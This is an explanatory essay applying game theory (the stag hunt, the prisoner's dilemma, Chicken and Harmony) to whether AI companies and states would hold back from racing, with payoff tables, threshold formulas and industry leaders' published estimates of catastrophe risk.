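# The case that restraint among AI developers is a stag hunt

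## What is a stag hunt, and what is claimed about AI developers?

A stag hunt is a situation in which everyone does best if all cooperate, and each would cooperate if sure that the others would, but cooperation can still fail because nobody is sure. It is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some writers call it an "assurance game" or "trust dilemma". Political scientists have long used the idea to explain why governments that all want peace arm against each other. In the 2020s several writers began to apply it to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

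Those companies compete hard on speed, yet in May 2023 the chief executives of all three signed a statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Commentators usually explain this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do. Writers who favour the stag hunt reply that a developer who takes the danger seriously would not want to press ahead alone, and does so only because it fears that its rivals will. If they are right, developers need to convince one another that they will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma that would not be enough, and they would 

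race unless their incentives changed.

### The hunters and the four payoffs

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Several hunters set out to trap a stag, which they can do only if every man keeps to his post. Any one of them could leave to chase a rabbit and would still eat, though less well than if they had caught the stag. The stag would then escape, and the men who had stayed would get nothing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the hunt as a model of relations between states, which have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. In his version, every hunter most prefers trapping the stag together (for states, general disarmament), then chasing a rabbit while the others stay put (being armed among the disarmed), then everyone chasing rabbits (an arms race), and finally staying at his post while another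 man leaves (being disarmed among the armed).

Two AI developers are enough to show the structure. Each either holds back, developing more slowly than it could (or not at all) for the sake of safety, or races, developing as fast as it can whether or not safety work keeps up. Game theorists label one player's payoffs from the four possible outcomes R (reward), T (temptation), P (punishment) and S (sucker's payoff). The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order matters for telling the two games apart.

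| What I do | What my rival does | Payoff to me | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | R | 2 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | T | 3 | 2 |
| Race | Races | P | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back | Races | S | 0 | 0 |

From best to worst, then, the orderings are:

- Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S
- Stag hunt: R > T ≥ P > S

In a stag hunt, T, the payoff for chasing a rabbit while the others hunt the stag, can equal P, the payoff when everyone chases rabbits, because a rabbit may feed a hunter equally well in either case.

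An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could switch to racing and get 3 instead of 2. The outcome in which only one races is not an equilibrium either, because the other could race too and get 1 instead of 0. If both race, a developer that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both developers would be better off with mutual restraint.

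In the stag hunt, mutual racing is again an equilibrium, for the same reason. But here mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, because a developer that abandons it sees its payoff drop from 3 to 2. These are the only two equilibria (leaving aside strategies in which players choose at random), and both players prefer mutual restraint.

### What the two games have in common

In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P) and prefer to race if the other side races (P > S). The games differ only in whether a player would rather race alone than join in mutual restraint. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would, so they have what Jervis calls "offensive as well as defensive incentives" to defect, while players in a stag hunt have only the defensive ones.

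Much of the evidence people offer about AI developers therefore cannot show which game they are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, calls the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a joint slowdown could reduce the danger, while a company or government that held back by itself might lose the race. The first claim compares R with P and the second compares P with S, and both also hold in a stag hunt. To show a prisoner's dilemma, the article would also need to show that a lab would rather race while its rivals held back than have everyone hold back.

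Jervis noticed a similar gap in W. G. Nicholson's 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain if it built and Russia did not, and would be much worse off if only Russia built. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing but would be no worse off strategically. On balance, then, building seemed better. Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis. Without R, the payoff when neither side builds, we can't tell which game the two empires were in. The familiar argument that "if we don't build it, they will" leaves out the same payoff.

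### The claim about AI developers

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made an early version of the argument in Time in 2023. A country can hope to win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but she wrote that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing could be the losing move. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person is tempted to sprint because someone else might. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, later distinguished the claim that companies are racing from the claim that their incentives reward racing. Cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do are racing, but whether any of them should want a horse depends on what is inside it.

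The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the case in terms of the four payoffs. If nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either keeps control and wins or loses control and ruins everyone. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first, and the first to arrive runs the same risk of losing control. The argument, in a form general enough to cover slowing down as well as stopping, is this:

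1. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would ruin the developer that caused it along with everyone else.
2. Racing makes such a catastrophe likelier, even if only one developer races.
3. Each developer thinks catastrophe likely enough, and bad enough, to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone (R > T).
4. Racing alone is at least as good for a developer as racing against others (T ≥ P).
5. If the others race, each developer would rather race than hold back (P > S).
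6. So developers are in a stag hunt. Each would hold back if sure enough that the others would, and races only for fear that they will not.

If restraint is a stag hunt, it follows only that mutual restraint is possible without penalties. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, and a player quite unsure of its rival may find racing the safer choice (game theorists call this risk dominance). Jervis noted that a hunter might doubt even a companion who also prefers to hunt the stag, because the companion might not understand the situation, might give in to the sight of a rabbit, or might himself distrust a third hunter. Voicing these doubts makes the others more nervous, which gives everyone more reason to leave the hunt.

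Most of the dispute is about premise 3. In a 2024 essay on superintelligence, Leopold Aschenbrenner doubted that any arms control agreement could last, because of the incentive to race ahead "and the fear that others will act on this incentive". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as an opposing view. Both sides accept the fear, but proponents of the stag hunt argument deny the incentive. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), like Aschenbrenner's essay, holds that each actor has a strong incentive to defect once others restrain themselves, because it would gain the advantages of moving first. Under the paper's stronger conditions, universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. Under its weaker conditions, universal acceleration is still an equilibrium but may not be the only one, so the game could be a stag hunt. Whether a developer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe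 is high enough to support premise 3 depends on how bad it thinks catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

Premise 5 can fail in the other direction if a developer would rather hold back even while its rival races. Restraint is then its best choice whatever its rival does, and it needs no reassurance. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this game Harmony. In the essay's main model, only the first superintelligence matters, so Harmony arises only if catastrophe is certain. In the discussion below the essay, its author allowed that Harmony would cover more cases if the losing developer's system could also cause a disaster, since joining the race would then add to the danger. Grace's suggestion that the best individual action "could be to move slowly and cautiously" is closer to Harmony than to a stag hunt, so it claims more than the six steps above.

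### Who the players are and what restraint could mean

The players may be companies or states. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, start with those two states and argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each. Companies and states may have different payoffs, and a company's interests may differ from those of its leaders, researchers or investors. Grace observed that people chasing fame and fortune may care a lot whether Meta beats Microsoft, while most of the public has little reason to. Premise 3 concerns whoever actually decides how fast to go.

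The argument can apply to a selfish developer, but only if the harm reaches that developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. By contrast, an algorithm that wrongly labels defendants as dangerous before trial mostly hurts the defendants. The company that sold it may lose very little, so fear of such harm gives it no selfish reason to avoid racing while others hold back.

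Restraint also covers different policies. Fudenberg and Koh treat it as a choice of speed, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Pacing lies between the two. The term came into use in 2026 for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary. The statement describes this as "the option to buy time" (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026), so a person could sign it without wanting to slow down yet. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*,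 2026).

These differences affect the payoffs. A company that skips some safety tests while its rivals run them takes a much smaller risk than one that builds superintelligence while nobody else does, so the same developer could be in a prisoner's dilemma over the tests and a stag hunt over superintelligence.

### What makes restraint easier

Jervis asked what would make cooperation likelier in either game, and his answer was better payoffs for cooperating, worse payoffs for defecting, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked this out for AI companies while all three were at OpenAI. In their paper a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in making its systems safe, secure and socially beneficial. It can go on competing in every other respect.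 Suppose it gives probability *p* to its rival cooperating. Then it does better to cooperate when

*p*R + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)P

Five factors make this easier to satisfy:

- High trust: a higher *p*.
- Shared upside: a higher R.
- Low exposure: a smaller loss from cooperating alone, and so a higher S.
- Low advantage: a lower T.
- Shared downside: a lower P.

With the stag hunt numbers in the table, the condition holds whenever *p* is above one half. If some arrangement made holding back alone less harmful, raising S from 0 to 0.5, *p* would only need to be above one third. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, the condition becomes 2*p* > 2*p* + 1, which is false however much developers trust each other. Someone would first have to raise R or lower T until holding back together beat racing alone, and liability law or fines might do that. Askell and colleagues therefore judge the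 stag hunt the easier problem. Any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not vice versa.

They do not say which of the two games AI companies are in. Their definition of a collective action problem covers both, because it requires only that each company expect to do better by defecting, given what it thinks the others will do. They deliberately weakened a stricter definition, which would require that each company do better by defecting whatever the others do. The stricter definition would exclude the stag hunt.

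They also argue that a stag hunt can arise without fear of catastrophe. When companies face the same choice repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation makes cheating less attractive, and the promise of future cooperation makes restraint more valuable. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can then resemble a stag hunt, as Jervis had also argued for states. But this works only if there is a later round to retaliate in. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could make the contest more like a game played once, giving companies less reason to cooperate.

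## How likely must catastrophe be before a developer would rather not race alone?

Premise 3 of the argument is that each developer would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Whether this holds depends on how likely a lone racer is to cause a catastrophe. Almost any developer would race alone if the chance were one in a million, and almost none would if it were nine in ten, so the threshold lies somewhere in between. A simple model shows what it depends on.

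### Deriving the threshold

Suppose two developers each choose once whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. A developer that wins, by building very advanced AI and keeping control of it, gets V, and its rival gets 0. If both hold back, each gets *r*, which lies between 0 and V. A catastrophe gives both −C, whoever caused it. Its probability is *p*₁ if one developer races and *p*₂ if both do. If both race and no catastrophe follows, each has an even chance of winning.

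The four payoffs are then:

- Both hold back: R = *r*
- I race alone: T = (1 − *p*₁)V − *p*₁C
- Both race: P = (1 − *p*₂)V/2 − *p*₂C
- My rival races alone: S = −*p*₁C

S is negative because a developer that holds back still suffers from its rival's accident. Premise 3 requires R > T, or

*r* > (1 − *p*₁)V − *p*₁C

Collecting the terms in *p*₁ gives *p*₁(V + C) > V − *r*, so restraint beats lone racing when

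*p*₁ > (V − *r*)/(V + C)

With V = 100, C = 100 and *r* = 50, the threshold is 50/200, or 25%. At that risk, racing alone is worth 75 − 25 = 50, the same as holding back together.

Racing alone is like a bet placed by a developer who already has the payoff from shared restraint, which is 50 in the example. The developer could gain 50 (rising to 100) or lose 150 (falling to −100). The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so the bet breaks even when the chance of losing is 1/4. In general, if the loss is *k* times the gain, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*). Raising C from 100 to 1,000 makes the loss 21 times the gain and lowers the threshold to 1/22, about 4.5%.

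The formula includes neither *p*₂ (how dangerous a two-sided race would be) nor the payoff from losing, because the developer is comparing mutual restraint with lone racing, and its rival holds back in both cases.

### Four games from one set of payoffs

Keeping V = 100, C = 100 and *r* = 50, and changing only the two probabilities, produces four different games.

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | R | T | P | S | Game |
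|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 | 80 | 20 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 50 | 40 | −10 | −30 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | −25 | −20 | Chicken |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 50 | 40 | −40 | −30 | Harmony (restraint is best whatever the rival does) |

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Here each developer would like to race alone, since 20% is below the threshold. But a two-sided race is so dangerous that a developer whose rival is determined to race does better to hold back (−20) than to race too (−25). The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one developer races and the other holds back. Reassurance would do harm in this game, because a developer that was sure its rival would hold back would race.

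We should expect Chicken if most of the danger comes from competition itself, with each side cutting safety work to stay ahead of the other, because a lone racer has nobody to stay ahead of. The common complaint that competition makes AI dangerous is therefore weaker support for the stag hunt than it seems. It is a reason to think *p*₂ is high, but premise 3 needs *p*₁ to be high.

Premise 5, that a developer would rather race if its rival does, has a threshold too. It holds when P > S, which rearranges to

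(*p*₂ − *p*₁)C < (1 − *p*₂)V/2

The left side is the extra damage a developer should expect from joining a race already under way, and the right side is what it should expect to win. With the illustrative payoffs and *p*₁ at 30%, the game is a stag hunt only if *p*₂ is below about 53%, and above that it is Harmony.

Making catastrophe worse therefore lowers the threshold for premise 3 but makes premise 5 harder to satisfy. With C = 1,000 and *p*₁ = 10%, *p*₂ has to stay below about 14% for the game to be a stag hunt. The first row of the table, a prisoner's dilemma when C was 100, becomes Harmony. A developer with those payoffs would have no reason to race whatever its rivals did, so fear of them could not explain why it raced. Anyone who argues both that catastrophe would be incomparably worse than winning would be good and that developers race only out of fear also has to argue that one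 more racer hardly increases the danger.

These numbers are all illustrative. Nobody has measured V, C or *r*, and real developers differ from one another and make more than one choice. Researchers also differ on whether races between states are stag hunts or prisoner's dilemmas. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, while the RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

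### The version on LessWrong

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses slightly different payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 0, and losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, assuming the winner takes all its gains from the loser. The probability of doom is the same however many sides race. The threshold then depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. It is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

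Giving the loser a negative payoff instead of 0 makes less difference than it seems to, because adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every comparison between them unchanged. In both models, shared restraint lies halfway between losing and winning. The worked example above, with its threshold of 25%, is the post's game with doom three times as bad as winning is good. The ratio looks different because V and C, both 100, are measured from losing, while the post's payoffs are measured from mutual restraint. A claim that doom is "nine times as bad" therefore means little unless the reader knows which outcome counts as zero.

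The assumption that catastrophe is equally likely whether one developer races or both do matters more. It rules out both chicken and Harmony unless catastrophe is certain. The post justifies it by arguing that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or stop anyone from building it. But this argument leaves out the possibility that a close race makes the first one less safe.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that a deal to stop would make sense only for someone whose probability of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a side that held back while its rival secretly built a well-behaved superintelligence would lose permanently and be unable to retaliate. The post answers that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, which is right for the choice between mutual restraint and racing alone. But how bad losing is does affect P and S, so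 the worse it is to be left behind, the surer a developer must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Ash's worry is a good reason to demand a lot of reassurance, but it does not show that no amount would be enough.

A footnote to the post considers the case where losing is less bad than winning is good. At a low enough probability of doom, both sides then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, a game called Deadlock. In the model used here, this can happen when *r* is less than half of V. With *r* = 20, *p*₁ = 5% and *p*₂ = 10%, mutual racing is worth 35 to each developer and mutual restraint only 20, so both would reject a treaty even if an outside party would enforce it perfectly.

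### What a developer gives up by holding back

The value of shared restraint, *r*, depends on the kind of restraint. With V and C at 100, the threshold is 50% if shared restraint is worth nothing, 40% if it is worth 20, and 10% if it is worth 80. For anyone who expects great things from AI, a permanent halt would have a low *r*, and the threshold would be near 50%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and writes that he feels the urgency personally. But he asks for a mild slowdown, under which "progress will still seem fast". That would leave *r* fairly close to V, so a developer who thought the arrangement safe would prefer it even if racing alone carried only a modest risk of catastrophe.

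A reader commenting on the LessWrong post first thought that even a modest chance of killing everyone was clearly worth avoiding, but then noticed that for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The post's author replied that government leaders mostly ignore life extension but that heads of AI companies "very well might" consider it. The same reader pointed out that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad if the winner gets to use the resources of the whole reachable universe as it likes. On the post's payoffs, that would put the threshold at 50% or higher.

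The threshold is lower if a rival shares most of a developer's values, because, as the reader suggested, the rival's victory would then preserve most of what the developer cares about. Winning outright is then only a little better than sharing. With *r* = 90, the threshold is 5%. Two American companies whose staff move between them might be in this position, at least if their leaders care more about how the future goes than about which company shapes it.

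The model also treats shared restraint as perfectly safe, which a mild slowdown would not be. Suppose a 10% chance of catastrophe remains even when everyone holds back. With the original payoffs, R falls from 50 to 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, and the threshold rises from 25% to 32.5%. A developer could therefore think AI extremely dangerous and still want to race alone, if it thought most of the danger would remain even if everyone held back. Premise 3 depends on how much danger lone racing adds. This is a problem for very mild restraint, which requires a developer to give up little but may also remove little of the risk.

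### Would a lone racer be safer?

So far *p*₁ has been the same for both developers. But a developer deciding whether to race alone cares about the risk from its own system, and it may think itself more careful than its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on who builds the systems, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anyone who believes this has reason to let *p*₁ differ between developers.

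Such beliefs can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without any developer being unusually reckless. Suppose an outside observer thinks either of two developers would run a 30% risk of catastrophe, whether it raced alone or beat the other in a race. The observer's figures make this a stag hunt, with payoffs of 50 for mutual restraint, 40 for lone racing, 5 for mutual racing and −30 for holding back alone. But suppose each developer puts its own risk at 15% and its rival's at 45%. Each then values lone racing at 70, mutual restraint at 50, mutual racing at 12.5 and holding back alone at −45, so each prefers to race whatever the other does. They can't both be right about which is safer, but neither has to be far wrong.

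A developer might also think that racing ahead would reduce the risk of catastrophe, because a long lead would let it stop just short of the dangerous point and use the lead for safety work, which it could not do with a rival close behind. Its lead would be longest if its rivals held back, so their restraint would make racing alone attractive. In the worked example, lone racing would again beat mutual restraint if the lead cut the risk from 30% to anything under 25%. Mutual restraint would also provide time for safety work, but the developer would then have to share the result.

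The usual reply is that nobody gains from winning something they can't control. Grace's image of cities dragging in wooden horses makes this point, and so does *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), although that essay mostly argues the other side. It ranks racing alone above mutual restraint and calls the result a permanent prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing eventually stops appealing even to selfish people because the fish run out, but a lead in AI doesn't run out and may grow. The essay allows an "escape hatch", however. A lone racer benefits only if it has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend, and racing makes a solution less likely. If it would probably lose control, racing alone belongs near the bottom of the racer's ranking, and the game moves towards a stag hunt. In the formula, this is a claim that *p*₁ is high.

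Some people inside the companies think it is. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that "without more robust alignment I expect we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the same week that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026, has the full post). If nobody knows what safety work would be enough, a lead of a few months is worth much less, because the developer would not know how to use the time.

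This weakens the case for lone racing but doesn't refute it. Christiano warns about superintelligence built without better alignment, and a confident developer could answer that it would use its lead to improve alignment first. Hubinger, who sees no plan, still puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at "more than 10%". That is a minimum, but someone who thought the prize plainly impossible to control would presumably have given a much higher figure. The reply establishes premise 3 only for a developer that believes the reply applies to itself, even with a lead. *Why AGI is not like climate change* makes the same point in reverse, arguing that a race can continue even if the prize isn't real, as long as the people deciding whether to build believe in it.

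In Grace's analogy, the cities have separate walls, so a horse full of soldiers ruins only the city that took it in. One reader of her essay objected that AI developers all live in the same city, so a rival's misaligned system would ruin them too. The correction is fair, but it concerns S, the payoff from holding back while a rival races, which the model above already includes. The shared danger gives a developer no reason to be the only one racing. Another reader concluded that the only two rational strategies were to play as hard as possible or to "find a way to stop the whole game", which are roughly the two equilibria of a stag hunt.

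### The estimates developers have given

People in the AI industry often estimate the probability that AI leads to disaster, which they call "p(doom)". When asked for his estimate at a public event in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Two years earlier he had put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told Senator Ted Cruz that annihilation by AI was "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within five to ten years (The Spectator, *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*). He was still giving 10 to 20% in July 2026. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for AI killing all humans within the next decade.

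Other leaders avoid numbers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as calling the risk "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as calling it "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If his estimate of the risk from racing alone is as low as that suggests, premise 3 probably fails for him, and a stag hunt requires the premise to hold for every player.

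Read as estimates of *p*₁, the percentages support premise 3 fairly easily. At 25%, a developer should prefer mutual restraint if its loss from catastrophe would be more than three times its gain from winning, both measured relative to mutual restraint. At 20% the loss must be more than four times the gain, and at 10% more than nine times. Most people would probably think extinction is worse than that. With the payoffs in the table, though, Amodei's 25% is exactly at the threshold and Musk's figures are below it. With C = 1,000, all the percentages are well above it.

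But these estimates are closer to *p*₂ than to *p*₁, because each describes the future the speaker expects, with several companies and at least two countries competing. If competition causes much of the danger, the risk from a lone racer would be lower than the published figure. An estimate with a deadline can instead be too low, because it includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in time. According to the radio station Gaydio, Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself. If he thought there was an even chance of that within ten years, an overall risk of 10% would mean a risk of about 20% once it happened. The first correction would lower the estimate and the second would raise it, but the public statements don't give enough detail to work out which is larger.

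The speakers are also not all describing the same event. Hubinger means the death of everyone, while Amodei's "really, really badly" is vaguer and could include some outcomes in which a developer loses without being destroyed. Amodei has also written that simply not building AI may leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. If part of his 25% were the chance of an authoritarian state winning, that part would be a reason to race, even though it would look like a reason for restraint in the overall figure.

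Musk does not fit the usual argument well. He expects humans to lose control to AI within ten years, as NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* reports, but hopes for "abundance for all" afterwards, so he apparently does not think losing control would itself be a catastrophe. After his company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, and that he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (quoted by Axios). Someone who would rather see superintelligence arrive than miss it, even if it went wrong, considers catastrophe less bad or waiting less valuable than the usual argument assumes, and either difference raises the probability of catastrophe at which they would rather not race alone.

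It is also unclear how reliable these numbers are. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that they have no data behind them and make a guess look scientific. Axios reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who himself gives 10 to 20%, also says that anyone offering such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how dangerous AI is, but less serious for working out which game developers are in, because that depends on what they believe, whether or not those beliefs are well founded. Still, a guess can change quickly. In the worked example, a developer who puts the probability of catastrophe at 26% prefers restraint and one who puts it at 24% prefers to race alone, and a rival would be unwise to rely on so small a difference.

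Leaders' published estimates of the risk may also be lower or higher than what they privately believe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about the danger, wrote that many executives soften their wording for the press and express more fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. But Axios notes that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors.

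Testing premise 3 directly would require asking a developer how likely catastrophe would be if it raced while everyone else held back, and how likely if it held back too. None of these statements includes either estimate. Leaders' offers to slow down if others do may be better evidence, since they concern the choice between racing alone and holding back with everyone else.

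## Is a race between states to superintelligence a stag hunt?

The argument about companies depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to do without them for a race between the United States and China. Theirs is an internal critique: they adopt their opponents' assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that these lead to the opposite conclusion. Anyone who wants to race, they argue, has to assume two things:

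1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. Otherwise a state could afford to come second.
2. States are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. Otherwise the rival might have no interest in building it, and there would be nobody to race against.

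Katzke and Futerman think three dangers follow. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project succeeded. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their own country, making a coup much easier. A state that wants above all to survive should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and should build it only if it expects its rival to.

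Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, which is a stag hunt. (Anyone who reads the row player's payoff first in their printed matrix, as is usual, will find the 2 and the 0 swapped, so that restraint is best whatever the rival does. But their text clearly describes a stag hunt.)

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and say that even a mild preference for restraint would be enough. Their assumption about survival allows this. If a state wants only security, and mutual restraint already provides it, winning is worth no more than mutual restraint. The threshold from the previous section, (V − *r*)/(V + C), then falls to zero, and any added danger is a reason not to race alone. But some advocates of racing want more than security. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for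 democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". For a state that values supremacy for its own sake, the probability of catastrophe matters again.

### Would a lone racer face these dangers?

For the race to be a stag hunt, these dangers have to threaten a state whose rival is holding back.

The risk of war gives a state a reason not to race alone. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a project might escape attack: its rivals do not understand what superintelligence means, they do not know how far the project has got, or they expect to win the race themselves. The first contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the size of the data centres makes the second unlikely. The third is possible only if the rivals are also racing, so a state racing alone may be in more danger of attack than one in a close race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a system of deterrence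 on this idea, in which states sabotage any rival that bids for dominance.

Attacking a nuclear power is dangerous, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They also cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war, though players in a game risk much less than governments do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about the effect of such threats. In his models of the same two countries, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes competition worse, and only adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

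The danger of war also differs from the danger of an accident because the rival chooses whether to attack, so it is in effect a penalty for racing. Katzke and Futerman write that the spectre of conflict "may be enforcement enough", so a stag hunt that depended on this danger would not be evidence that restraint can work without enforcement. It would also be little evidence about two companies in the same country, since they can't bomb each other's data centres.

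Loss of control would be just as disastrous for a lone racer, but it might be less likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing raises the risk in two ways. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and a sudden leap leaves little time to develop new methods of control. Competition also draws money and people away from safety work. Both arguments are weaker if the rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state that developed superintelligence unimpeded could gain a decisive advantage through gradual progress. They consider this unlikely, but a lone racer would come closest to that position.

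The risk of concentrated power does not depend on the rival. But a coup harms citizens, while the people deciding whether to race might be the ones who end up in charge. Katzke and Futerman also make this argument only for the United States, whose democracy the race is supposed to protect. They would need a different version for China's leaders, who might fear a rival faction but have no liberal democracy to lose.

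### How much would each state need to know?

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could enable cooperation even if it were far from perfect. With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They write that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, but this is not quite right, because it also depends on how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing would be unchanged, yet each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

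Another of their examples requires much more assurance that the rival won't build. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build it instead if it stops. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. If the risks of war and a coup raised the total danger of going ahead to 40%, it would need to be only a little more than 60% sure. So loose verification is enough only if the dangers are large, even if small dangers are enough to make the race a stag hunt.

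Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would rule out a treaty covering all military AI, which is hard to tell apart from civilian AI, but not one covering superintelligence. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that outsiders can see, and no army or economy yet depends on it. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computing power.

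### Adding more dangers and doubting the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also begin *Against racing to AGI* by granting their opponents' assumptions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible soon, that controlling it would allow one state to dominate the rest, that a state's security depends on who gets it, and that others are racing or will. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field.

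They make three arguments about the dangers:

- Losing control is only one of at least five catastrophic risks. The others are misuse by whoever controls the system, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions until society collapses, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. A state that expects to solve alignment still has the other four to deal with.
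- Many remedies are social. Treaties, legislation and public deliberation take time, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up.
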